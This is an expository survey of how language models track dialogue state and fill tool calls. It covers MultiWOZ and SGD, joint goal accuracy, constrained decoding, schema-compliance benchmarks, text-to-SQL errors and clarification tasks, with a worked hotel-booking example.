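# Reliability of Language Models in Tool and Database Use: Where Exact State Tracking Breaks Down

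## Dialogue states, tool calls and the database behind them

Tool use means letting a language model act on other software. The model writes a structured request, such as a database search or a hotel booking, and an ordinary program carries it out. The model has to fill in the request with exact values from a conversation that may run for dozens of messages. It may need to know which dates the user gave, which order number the last search returned, or which of two addresses is current. State tracking means keeping those values correct as the conversation continues. One wrong value can spoil the whole task, for example when the model books a room for the wrong date.

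Researchers first measured this problem in task-oriented dialogue, before language models used tools. *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking* (Hegde, Kesiraju and colleagues, 2025) defines task-oriented systems as conversational systems with specific, preset goals, such as booking a flight or ordering food. Most of that field's vocabulary also applies to the agents of 2026, and researchers still test new models on its two main datasets.

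### From text to a structured request

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, has had further training on instructions and conversations with good answers, so it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Li, Chen and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (2024) that the input to such a model typically opens with a system prompt, which sets the assistant's role and rules, followed by the user's and assistant's messages.

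The output is still text, and a database search fails if that text only approximates the stored value. If the price column of a hotel table contains only "cheap", "moderate" and "expensive", a search for "not too pricey" finds no rows. Other values can't even be guessed from the wording of the conversation. In *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, one customer wants to return a water bottle, and the agent has to pass the item number 2366567022 and the payment method credit_card_1061405.

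Developers can write pattern-matching code to extract values from a model's prose, but Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the Claude documentation, treats such code as a sign that the developer should have defined a tool. A tool definition gives the function's name, a description, and a schema for its arguments. The example in OpenAI's guide, *Function calling*, is a weather function that takes a location, which may be any string, and a unit, which must be either celsius or fahrenheit. The model fills in a JSON object (JSON is a plain-text notation for named fields), and the application reads it. A schema can enforce the shape of that object, but it can't ensure that the location is the city the user meant.

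### The classical pipeline

A classical task-oriented dialogue system keeps a belief state, a set of slot-value pairs that records everything the user has asked for so far. Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.2*, describe the usual chain of modules. A state tracker reads the dialogue history and produces the belief state, which the system uses to query a database or call an API. A policy module then decides what to do next, such as asking for a missing date or proposing a hotel, and a generation module puts the decision into words.

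Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, rebuilt this chain from the instruction-tuned models of the time, and their version shows the moving parts well. At each turn they call the model three times:

1. The first call names the domain under discussion, such as hotel or train.
2. The second call gets a description of that domain with its slots, plus the history, and returns a JSON object with the slots that changed in this turn.
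3. Ordinary code merges the changes into the running belief state and looks up matching entries. The third call then gets the history, the state and the matches, and writes the reply.

The models report only changes in the second step because, in preliminary experiments, they struggled to list every active slot at every turn. The code that merges these changes keeps all other values, so a wrong value stays in the record until a later turn overwrites it.

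### The agent loop

The modern tool-calling loop doesn't keep a separate record of the dialogue state. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the application sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, and the model returns an ordinary answer or a tool call. If it returns a call, the application, not the model, runs the function, appends the call and its output to the conversation, and sends the conversation back. This repeats until the model returns an answer.

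Yao and colleagues built their tasks around this loop. Neither the agent nor the simulated user can see the database directly. The agent can read or change it only by calling functions. The retail domain has fifteen of these, seven of which can write to the database. The agent must also follow a policy document with rules such as which orders a customer may exchange.

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) contrasts agents with the classical design by how each produces the query $q_t$ from the history $H_t$ up to turn $t$. An agent computes $q_t = f(H_t)$ directly, while a classical system first computes a belief state $B_t$ from $H_t$ and then builds $q_t$ from $B_t$ alone. A developer can inspect $B_t$ and find a mistake before it reaches the database. An agent has no such state to inspect, and its history contains both old and new values.

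The two designs are similar enough that Li and colleagues could express dialogue state tracking as function calling. They treat each domain as a function and each slot as an argument, so tracking a hotel search becomes writing a call to find_book_hotel. At each turn that concerns a domain, the model writes a call containing everything the user has asked for in that domain so far, so the call serves as a belief state. An ordinary agent, by contrast, calls a function only when it needs something and passes only the arguments that function takes.

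Developers gave up the record mostly because trackers needed annotated conversations for each domain, which took a lot of labour to produce. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes an "ontology bottleneck" in which a new restaurant API typically required new training data. A general model avoids this work by reading a tool description and calling the tool.

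### MultiWOZ and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset

Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, collected 10,438 written conversations between crowd workers, with one side playing a tourist and the other a clerk at an information centre. The conversations cover seven domains (attraction, hospital, police, hotel, restaurant, taxi and train), and 7,032 of them involve at least two. The clerk typed the tourist's wishes into a web form, which queried the database and kept its contents from one turn to the next. The clerks were therefore running the classical pipeline by hand, and the form's contents became the reference belief states. Some tasks were designed to make values change partway through, by including a requirement that no database entry could meet and a fallback for the tourist to use on hearing this, for example British food if there was no Australasian restaurant.

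The MultiWOZ labels are noisy. Zang and colleagues report that the first major revision, MultiWOZ 2.1, fixed 32% of the state annotations, across 40% of the turns. They then found and fixed errors in a further 17.3% of utterances. Some reference values appeared nowhere in the dialogue, and clerks disagreed about whether to record a value that the system proposed and the user only accepted. Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) corrected the validation and test sets again in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, and all eight trackers they ran scored much higher than on version 2.1. A good part of the apparent model error in older MultiWOZ scores was therefore error in the labels.

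Google Research released the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) a year after MultiWOZ. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) wanted systems to handle services that were not in their training data, so they made the schema part of the input. Each service comes with plain-language descriptions of its slots and its intents, which are the things the service can do. Each intent lists required slots, which the system must fill before calling it, and optional slots with default values. Two services in the same domain may have different slots. For example, one flight service has a slot for the number of stops, while another has a yes-or-no slot for direct flights only. These schemas look a lot like modern tool definitions, and *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* links SGD to the Model Context Protocol,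 a current standard for describing tools to models.

Two programs simulated the outline of each SGD conversation, and crowd workers reworded it. The labels come directly from the simulator, so annotation errors are rare, but critics doubt that simulated conversations are natural. The dataset spans 20 domains and 45 services across its training and evaluation parts. Rastogi and colleagues compare the training parts of the two datasets as follows.

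| Training part | MultiWOZ | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 8,438 | 16,142 |
| Domains | 7 | 16 |
| Slots | 24 | 214 |
| Distinct slot values | 4,510 | 14,139 |
| Average turns per dialogue, both speakers | 13.46 | 20.44 |

Slot counts for MultiWOZ vary between papers. Many later evaluations keep five domains and count hotel-area and restaurant-area separately, which gives 30. Both datasets are still used; Dokme and Heck ran eight instruction-tuned models on them in 2026.

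### One booking in six turns

The booking below is invented, with slots borrowed from the hotel domain of MultiWOZ. The database has five hotels.

| Name | Area | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Lodge | north | cheap |
| Finch House | north | moderate |
| Quayside Rooms | south | cheap |
| Marlow Hotel | south | moderate |
| Elm Court | centre | expensive |

The two tools are find_hotel, which takes an area and a price range and returns matching rows, and book_hotel, which takes a name, a number of people, a day and a length of stay and writes a reservation. At turn 4, the user changes the area.

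| Turn | The user wants | Belief state after the turn | Tool call | Rows returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a hotel in the north | area=north | find_hotel(area="north") | Alder Lodge, Finch House |
| 2 | something cheap | area=north, pricerange=cheap | find_hotel(area="north", pricerange="cheap") | Alder Lodge |
| 3 | room for two people | area=north, pricerange=cheap, people=2 | no call | none |
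| 4 | the south instead | area=south, pricerange=cheap, people=2 | find_hotel(area="south", pricerange="cheap") | Quayside Rooms |
| 5 | to arrive on Friday | area=south, pricerange=cheap, people=2, day=friday | no call | none |
| 6 | three nights, booked now | area=south, pricerange=cheap, people=2, day=friday, stay=3 | book_hotel(name="Quayside Rooms", people=2, day="friday", stay=3) | new reservation: Quayside Rooms, 2 people, Friday, 3 nights |

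A classical system would repeat its search at turns 3 and 5. An agent has no reason to, so the number of people, which the user gives at turn 3, exists only as a remark in the history until the booking puts it in structured form three turns later. For the call at turn 4, the agent has to take the area from the newest message and the price range from two turns earlier, and leave out "north", which is outdated but still appears in the conversation and in two earlier tool calls. The hotel's name is not in the belief state because it comes from a returned row. The MultiWOZ clerks disagreed on this kind of value.

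### Slot F1, joint goal accuracy and task success

Slot F1 scores each slot-value pair separately. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted pairs that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of reference pairs that the tracker found, and $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. The reference contains 1+2+3+3+4+5 = 18 pairs over the six turns. Suppose a tracker writes pricerange=moderate at turn 2, never corrects it, and gets everything else right. Five of its 18 predicted pairs, the price entries from turns 2 to 6, are wrong, so precision, recall and F1 are all 13/18, or 0.72.

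Joint goal accuracy (JGA) gives credit only for a perfect record. It is the share of turns at which the predicted belief state equals the reference:

$$\text{JGA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{B}_t = B_t]$$

The same tracker makes one mistake, at turn 2, and the error stays in the cumulative state through turn 6. Only turn 1 is correct, so its JGA is 1/6, about 17%.

A high JGA would be hard to reach even if errors did not carry over from one turn to the next. With five slots, each right 97% of the time and independently of the others, the whole state is right with probability $0.97^5$, about 86%. To get the whole state right 97% of the time, each slot would have to be right about 99.4% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real errors persist and are not independent. It still helps explain why SOM-DST, a 2020 tracker, had a slot F1 of 0.92 but a JGA of only 0.52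 when Kim, Yoon and colleagues re-ran it for *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022).

Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022) argue in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* that JGA can be too harsh. In one MultiWOZ dialogue, the same tracker left out two hotel details that only the system had mentioned and scored 2/6, although two of the four failed turns contained no new mistake. They propose giving partial credit to a turn whose only errors carry over from earlier turns. If the mistake happened $x$ turns earlier, the turn earns $1-e^{-\lambda x}$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the penalty fades. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the tracker with the wrong price range would get 61% instead of 17%. When eleven people rated 100 conversations, their satisfaction correlated weakly with both this score (0.37) and JGA (0.33). For a booking,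 JGA still seems closer to the truth, because an old mistake sends the user to the wrong hotel just as a new one does. Slot accuracy, a lenient alternative, is much worse because it also credits every slot that is correctly empty. Dey and colleagues calculate that a tracker predicting nothing would score about 81% on MultiWOZ 2.1.

JGA figures from different papers may not be directly comparable because the matching rules differ. Hudeček and Dušek allow minor typos, and MultiWOZ 2.2 accepts any of several listed forms of a value, such as "18:00" and "6pm".

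Task success is the share of interactions in which the user's goal is met. Budzianowski and colleagues check whether the system offered a suitable entity and then answered every question the user asked about it. SGD has no annotated goals, so Hudeček and Dušek count a dialogue as a success if the system captured all slots correctly and supplied all the information requested. In the invented booking, success means one reservation with the right hotel, party size, day and length of stay. Assuming the user's messages stay the same whatever the system does, four trackers would perform as follows.

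| Tracker's mistake | Slot F1 | JGA | Hotel booked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 6/6 | Quayside Rooms | yes |
| Price range wrong from turn 2 on | 0.72 | 1/6 | Marlow Hotel | no |
| Area stays "north" after turn 4 | 0.83 | 3/6 | Alder Lodge | no |
| Area "centre" at turns 1 to 3, then correct | 0.83 | 3/6 | Quayside Rooms | yes |

The last two rows have identical tracking scores but opposite outcomes. In the last row, the user's change of mind happens to remove the error before the booking. In the row above, the tracker misses that same change, so the system uses the outdated value. Neither slot F1 nor JGA depends on when a value is used. A live user might also notice an offer in the wrong part of town and object, which a recorded dialogue can't show.

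These tracking scores require a written belief state to compare with the reference, and some agents don't write one. An experimenter can ask for it, but writing out a belief state is a different task from acting. Without one, graders can still assess the agent's calls, its replies and the database it leaves behind. Yao and colleagues therefore compare the final database with the required one (final-state grading) and report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task.

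## Output that parses but says the wrong thing

A tool call can fail at three levels. The text may not be valid JSON, so a program can't parse it. It may parse but break the schema, for instance by giving a word where the schema requires a number. Or it may fit the schema but contain the wrong values. The last call in the invented booking should be `{"name": "Quayside Rooms", "people": 2, "day": "friday", "stay": 3}`. Here is a failing version for each level, assuming the schema requires whole numbers for `people` and `stay`.

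| Level | Failing output | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | `{"name": "Quayside Rooms", "people": 2 "day": "friday", "stay": 3}` | no comma after the 2 |
| Schema | `{"name": "Quayside Rooms", "people": "two", "day": "friday", "stay": 3}` | "two" is text, not a number |
| Values | `{"name": "Alder Lodge", "people": 2, "day": "friday", "stay": 3}` | a hotel in the north, which the user no longer wants |

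Ordinary software catches the first two faults, and the application can ask the model to try again. The booking system accepts the third call, and the guest gets a room in the wrong part of town.

All three happen in practice. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested several open models on turning doctors' notes into JSON. A very common parsing failure was a formatting tag around an otherwise good object, and one model left out commas. At the schema level, *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, found that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters often returned the schema itself instead of filling it in.

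### Constrained decoding

Developers can prevent most parsing and schema failures with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema. It works as follows:

1. The engine (the software that enforces the constraint) turns the schema into rules that it can check quickly. These often take the form of a finite-state automaton, a map of states in which each state determines what may come next.
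2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
3. The engine looks up the current state and applies a mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. The engine divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.
5. The automaton moves to its next state, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the output is complete.

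Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule for the next token $x_t$, given the text so far, as a proportionality. With the division spelled out, it is

$$p_{\text{con}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ allowed}]}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ allowed}]}$$

Suppose the schema allows only two hotel names, Marlow Hotel and Quayside Rooms, and each word is one token. The model gives "Marlow" a probability of 0.48 as the first word, "Quayside" 0.32 and "The" 0.20. The engine blocks "The" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.80, which gives 0.60 and 0.40. After "Marlow", the model gives "Inn" 0.95 and "Hotel" 0.05. After "Quayside", it gives "Rooms" 0.90. The schema allows only one second word for each name, so the engine raises that word's probability to 1.

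| Name | Probability with no constraint | Probability under the mask | Share of the unconstrained probability of valid names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow Hotel | 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.024 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Quayside Rooms | 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.288 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The model was twelve times more likely to write Quayside Rooms than Marlow Hotel without the constraint, but Marlow Hotel comes out more often once the constraint is applied. The mask allowed "Marlow" because one valid name starts that way, even though the model would mostly have continued it to "Marlow Inn", which doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues call this kind of masking myopic. Grammar-aligned decoding methods aim for the distribution in the last column instead, but sampling from it exactly is intractable, so they approximate it.

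Constrained decoding guarantees only that the output will parse and fit the schema, provided the engine supports the whole schema and the model finishes before its token limit. Both hotel names in the example are valid, and the schema doesn't record which one the user chose.

### How many schemas the engines can enforce

Whether an engine supports the whole schema matters a lot. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines on them. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted and how many its output complied with. Their collections range from function signatures to large GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

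| Engine | Function signatures: accepted | Complied | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The first four rows use a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so the OpenAI row isn't directly comparable. The engines still fail in different ways. OpenAI's engine rejected most large schemas, but its output complied with the ones it accepted. XGrammar rejected fewer schemas but enforced them less strictly. On the official JSON Schema test suite, it let invalid output through in 38 of 45 feature categories. Outlines mostly timed out.

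*ExtractBench* (2026) shows the same split between simple and complex schemas. Turning on the providers' structured-output modes lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, because the providers rejected some schemas. One was a résumé schema for which models had produced valid output 62% of the time from a prompt alone.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra et al., 2026) tested models on requests from real users of a web-scraping library. GPT-5.6 complied with the schema in 98.8% of 2,761 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98.3%, counting retries in a looser JSON mode after a rejection. Excluding rate-limited calls, Claude's provider rejected 4.5% of requests in the simplest group of schemas and 91% in the most complex. When the provider accepted a schema, compliance was 99.9%. Schema errors are therefore nearly solved for a tool like book_hotel, which has four flat arguments. Developers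 with deeply nested schemas may have to simplify them or check the output afterwards.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

A better prompt could fix some of the errors that Hudeček and Dušek saw in 2023, and tool names are part of the prompt. Small models often call a plausible tool that isn't on the list. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, suspected that such models fall back on names from their training data, so they renamed the tools to match those names.

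PA-Tool renames a tool by giving the model its description and having the model propose a name 32 times. It then counts each proposal's near-duplicates, meaning the other proposals that differ from it by edits of at most a fifth of the longest proposal's length. The proposal with the most near-duplicates becomes the new name, and a lookup table links it to the original. For example, Figlet, a tool that converts text into ASCII lettering, became ascii_converter. PA-Tool renames parameters the same way.

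On MetaTool, a test of choosing among 199 tools, renaming cut Llama 3.1 8B's calls to non-existent tools by 80% and its confusions between tools with similar functions by 24%. On RoTBench, the same model chose the right tool 68.6% of the time, up from 58.1%, but identified the right parameters only 18.1% of the time, up from 17.1%. It also improved only slightly on whole tasks, from 9.7% to 11.1% in the retail part of τ-bench.

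Constrained decoding can do more than PA-Tool to prevent invented names. On RoTBench, Qwen2.5 7B chose the right tool 49.5% of the time with the original names, 55.2% with PA-Tool and 78.1% when the decoder allowed only names on the list. On MetaTool, though, constrained decoding had mixed results, and combining the two methods usually worked better than using either alone.

The idea about training may also explain less of the gain than it seems to. When two annotators renamed the MetaTool tools by hand, Llama 3.1 8B performed almost as well as it did with PA-Tool's names. Human raters preferred the PA-Tool names about 52% of the time and the originals about 10%. Much of the benefit could come from replacing opaque brand names with descriptive ones, which any developer can do. Larger models gain less on average, though GPT-4.1 mini still improved by 12 points on tasks that need several tools.

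### Valid objects with wrong values

Models still get many values wrong when their output fits the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema to fill in. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fit the schema 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of individual values and 46.9% of whole objects right.

That gap probably overstates the practical problem. The scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" fails where the reference has "American", and a correct list in the wrong order fails too. The team also turned off the models' reasoning where it could. But near misses still matter for agents, because a database search is just as strict about wording. The sixth-ranked model comes from the team's own company.

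Restaurant orders are a cleaner test because the menu determines which orders are correct. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 orders written for the study, each with a known correct answer. With the schema enforced, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, fit the schema every time but got 81.3% of orders exactly right. It got 83.0% right when the schema was only described in the prompt, a difference within the noise. Qwen3 30B also fit the schema every time but got about 31% right. When asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, it ordered both with avocado.

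Some wrong orders matter much more than others. With the schema enforced, gpt-oss-120b never accepted an order it should have refused or queried, such as one that conflicts with an allergy. Gemma 2 2B wrongly accepted orders in 41.7% of all cases, including satay noodles for a customer allergic to peanuts. Li recommends checking every order against the menu and safety rules before executing it, and asking the customer when a check fails.

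Wrong values also outnumber schema errors in FuncBenchGen, a synthetic test of chained function calls. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends that developers report validity and correctness separately, which seems right because validity is a weak predictor of correctness.

### Whether the format itself causes errors

Some of those wrong values might come from the formatting requirement. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter formats lowered performance more. Will Kurt replied in a blog post the same year that the prompts were inadequate and the schemas badly designed. Geng and colleagues then ran three of the disputed tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using Kurt's prompts and a schema that put a reasoning field before the answer. With every constrained-decoding engine they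 tried, the model did at least as well as it did without constraints. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%.

Field order matters because a model writes from left to right. If the schema has only an answer field, the model has to answer without first writing out its working.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing, in four formats. For the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), they compared accuracy with and without the format for each combination of model, reasoning task and format. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 combinations. In 36 of these, the change was already present when the prompt only asked for the format, so the mask causes little of the loss. Three of the newer closed models (Claude Haiku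 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did no worse on average when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing JSON hurt their performance little or not at all, although GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when the API enforced other formats such as XML.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, seems to contradict this. On hard competition maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. The schema probably explains the drop. Fan's JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required separate fields for the approach, the known values, and every step with its verification. Fan attributes most of Haiku's drop to it often running out of tokens before it finished. Truncation can't explain everything, because the older GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition,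 but that is a difference of seven problems out of 133. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Fan's result on forced function calls matters more for agents. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the maths problems in free text but 10% when the API forced it to answer through a function call. In the function calls, it wrote only the arguments, with no working.

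Enforcing a schema can make a small model less accurate, even on a simple tool call. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5 1.5B schedule meetings. Every call was valid whether the schema was enforced or only included in the prompt, but enforcement reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote 180. Duration was the only error in 102 of the 104 failures, so this looks more like a quirk of one field than a general loss of ability. It is still a reason to avoid enforcing a schema that the model already follows without help.

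In all these studies, the remedy is to let the model reason in free text before it writes the structured output. This recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini, and Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss with either a second formatting pass or a hidden reasoning stage. Current agents usually reason before they call a tool, so the dispute now mostly concerns small models and schemas that leave no room for reasoning.

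### SQL that runs and returns the wrong rows

SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and many agents write it directly instead of calling a function like find_hotel. Translating a question into SQL is known as text-to-SQL. Suppose a user wants a cheap or moderate hotel in the south, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT name FROM hotel
WHERE area = 'south' AND pricerange = 'cheap' OR pricerange = 'moderate';
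```

SQL applies AND before OR, so this query finds cheap hotels in the south and moderate hotels anywhere. On the five-hotel database, it returns Quayside Rooms, Marlow Hotel and Finch House, which is in the north. Brackets around the two price conditions would fix the query. A constrained decoder with a complete SQL grammar would accept either version, and the database reports no error.

Researchers run the model's query and compare the rows it returns with those from a reference query. The share that match, called execution accuracy, is reliable only if the reference queries are correct, and often they aren't. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the annotations they audited in BIRD, a leading benchmark, and 62.8% of those they audited in Spider 2.0-Snow. Correcting the BIRD labels changed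 agents' scores by −7% to +31% and moved some agents up to nine places in the ranking.

Models may also have seen the answers. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), 20.9% of the queries that Anthropic's Opus model wrote on its own matched the text of BIRD's reference SQL. When Opus also saw a smaller model's candidate queries, it agreed with the old result on 39 of the 83 questions whose reference result changed in a 2025 revision, and with the new result on 26. The difference wasn't significant. Small differences between BIRD scores probably mean very little.

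Repairing broken queries is still hard for fairly recent models. *BIRD-RL* (2026) reports that, of 500 such SQL problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46.2% or 48.2%, depending on the set-up.

### When the question needs a conversation

Those tests give the model the whole question at once, but in *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 600 tasks in which the first request is deliberately incomplete. It may use a vague phrase such as "elderly people", or depend on a definition that the team removed from the documentation. The model has to ask a simulated user for the missing information. If it solves the first part, it gets a follow-up request, which may depend on a table that the first query created or changed. Test cases check each query by running it.

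The simulated user is itself a language model, and a poorly designed one gives away the answer. Ordinary simulators mishandled up to 67.4% of the questions they should have refused. The team cut this failure rate to as little as 2.7% by making their simulator classify each question before replying, as one about a planned ambiguity, another reasonable question or an improper request.

In the conversational setting, the model asks its questions, submits a query and gets one chance to correct it. In the agentic setting, it decides when to explore the database, read the documentation, ask the user or submit. Both settings limit the number of actions. The table gives the share of tasks solved by each of four of the seven models.

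| Model | Conversational: first part | Both parts | Agentic: first part | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |

All of these models date from 2025, so the scores don't show what the agents of late 2026 can do. The limits on actions also lower the scores. The more lasting result concerns GPT-5, which came last in the conversational setting and first in the agentic one. Its success rate rose significantly when Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifying conversations that Qwen3-Coder or o3-mini had held, so GPT-5 could write the SQL but had not asked for the right information.

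Work from 2026 supports this. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) had models question simulated users about ambiguous and unanswerable requests. The models lost the most accuracy when they answered without asking. Once the user had supplied the missing detail, the models' SQL was nearly as accurate as when they had that detail from the start. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) isolates the skill of asking by keeping only the BIRD-Interact tasks that a model can solve once it has all the clarifications.

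*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) adds two difficulties that earlier benchmarks didn't specifically target. One clarification may depend on the answer to another, and users may withdraw something they had already settled. When users do this, the model has to remove that condition from its query and leave the rest alone, as the booking agent had to drop "north" and keep "cheap".

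## Extracting what the user wants, turn by turn

When a user moves a hotel search from the north to the south, a tracker can either write out the whole belief state again or write only area=south and let ordinary code keep the rest.

### Rewriting the record or editing it

*Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) expresses the change-only design as a set $\Delta y^t$ of slot-value pairs to add or delete at turn $t$, which updates the previous state:

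$$y^t = y^{t-1} \cup \Delta y^t$$

The union sign is shorthand, because replacing a value also means deleting the old one. Midway through the invented booking, the two designs would write the following.

| Turn | Whole-state tracker writes | Change-only tracker writes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | area=north, pricerange=cheap, people=2 | people=2 |
| 4 | area=south, pricerange=cheap, people=2 | area=south |
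| 5 | area=south, pricerange=cheap, people=2, day=friday | day=friday |

A tracker that rewrites the whole state each turn is prone to dropping slots. At turn 5 it has to repeat people=2, which the user mentioned two turns earlier, and it may leave it out, though it can restore the value at turn 6. A change-only tracker can't lose a value this way, but its mistakes tend to persist. If it misses "something cheap" at turn 2, the price range stays empty unless the user repeats the request or the tracker later fills it in from the earlier turn.

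Suppose every pair a tracker writes is correct with the same probability, independently of the others, and it never writes a pair it shouldn't. The two designs then have the same expected JGA. At turn 5, for example, each needs four correct pairs, whether it wrote them all at that turn or over several turns. So if a tracker does better by writing only the changes, it must be because each pair is easier to get right when it comes from the newest message.

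In *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Dialogue State Tracking*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, track 100 dialogues by writing either the changes at each turn or the whole state. Joint goal accuracy was 58.7% with changes and 47.9% with whole states. When Codex wrote changes, its accuracy on the changes alone stayed high throughout a dialogue, while its accuracy on the full state fell as slots built up. The type of label also affected which examples Codex saw in its prompt, so the difference between the designs may not come entirely from what Codex was asked to write.

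### Four ways to turn a language model into a tracker

Hu and colleagues treated tracking as text-to-SQL. Their prompt describes each domain as a database table with three rows of sample values, and includes up to ten labelled turns that a search program retrieves from the training data. It ends with the previous belief state and the latest exchange. Codex then writes a query whose WHERE clause contains the changes to that state, such as area = 'south'. Codex's JGA was 58.7% with the SQL format and 49.1% with ordinary slot-value lists. Leaving out older messages saves space but makes a missed value harder to recover, since the words that gave it are no longer in the prompt.

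In *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking*, Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT no examples. The first message explained the task, described the slots in plain language and listed the permitted values for some of them. Each later message contained only the next exchange. ChatGPT replied with changes in JSON, and code combined them into a running record that ChatGPT never saw. Its JGA was 31.5%, while the best trackers trained on MultiWOZ at the time scored close to 60%.

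A slower method is to ask about one slot at a time. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking*, gave the model the dialogue so far and the name of one slot, and it returned that slot's value or "none". Producing a whole state this way takes 49 requests per turn on MultiWOZ 2.2, one for each slot. They ran ChatGPT this way and also tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model, by training added parameters equal to 0.12% of its size. To keep the tuned model, LDST, from depending on one exact prompt, they varied the instructions during training and included the slot descriptions and lists of possible values only half the time.

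In Li and colleagues' function-calling method, the model rewrites everything known about the current domain at each turn. It first picks a function from short descriptions, then receives that function's full specification and writes the arguments. When GPT-3.5 had to do both in one step, its joint goal accuracy (JGA) fell from 38.6% to 30.2%. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 7,200 dialogues from other datasets, after which it performed almost as well as GPT-4.

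| Method | Model | What it writes | MultiWOZ 2.1 | MultiWOZ 2.2 | MultiWOZ 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Codex, with retrieved examples | changes, as SQL | 50.7% | – | 62.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Codex, with one fixed example | changes, as SQL | – | – | 35.3% |
| Heck and colleagues | ChatGPT | changes, as JSON | 31.5% | – | – |
| Feng and colleagues | ChatGPT | one slot at a time | – | 61.5% | 83.2% |
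| Feng and colleagues | LDST, tuned | one slot at a time | – | 60.7% | 79.9% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 | a domain's whole state, as a call | 38.7% | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, tuned | a domain's whole state, as a call | 37.7% | 37.9% | – |

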